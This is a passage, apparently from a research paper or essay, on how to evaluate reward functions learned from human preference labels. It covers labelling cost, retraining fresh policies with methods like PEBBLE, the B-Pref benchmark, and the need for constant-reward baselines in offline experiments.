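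Collecting human labels is the main burden. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, ten runs with 1,400 new labels each would take 12 to 19 hours of answering. Offline experiments can reuse one set of labels for every run, but the spread between runs then doesn't include differences between people. Shin and colleagues' pilot study shows that a small human experiment can be informative when it has the right controls. Six people answered questions about the medium maze, and training on their labels gave a score of 123, compared with 135 for the true reward. Training with a reward of zero gave a score of 35, so the human labels recovered 88% of the true reward's gain over a zero reward.

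Training a fresh policy matters most for methods like PEBBLE, whose reward changes during training. An early version of the reward might teach a robot arm to reach for a handle, and a later version might teach it to pull. If the later version no longer rewards reaching, the original policy still succeeds because it has already learned to reach, but a fresh policy might never find the handle. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the true one over an episode and found them reasonably well aligned. However, those episodes came from the policy PEBBLE had trained, and an untrained policy passes through different states. *B-Pref* lists how learned rewards behave under new starting positions or changed physics as an open question.

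If a policy trained from scratch on the learned reward succeeds from new starting positions and with a different algorithm, that is good evidence that the reward describes the task. In offline training, the comparison must still include a policy trained on a constant reward, because a policy trained from scratch on the Hopper recordings would probably hop well whatever the reward was.
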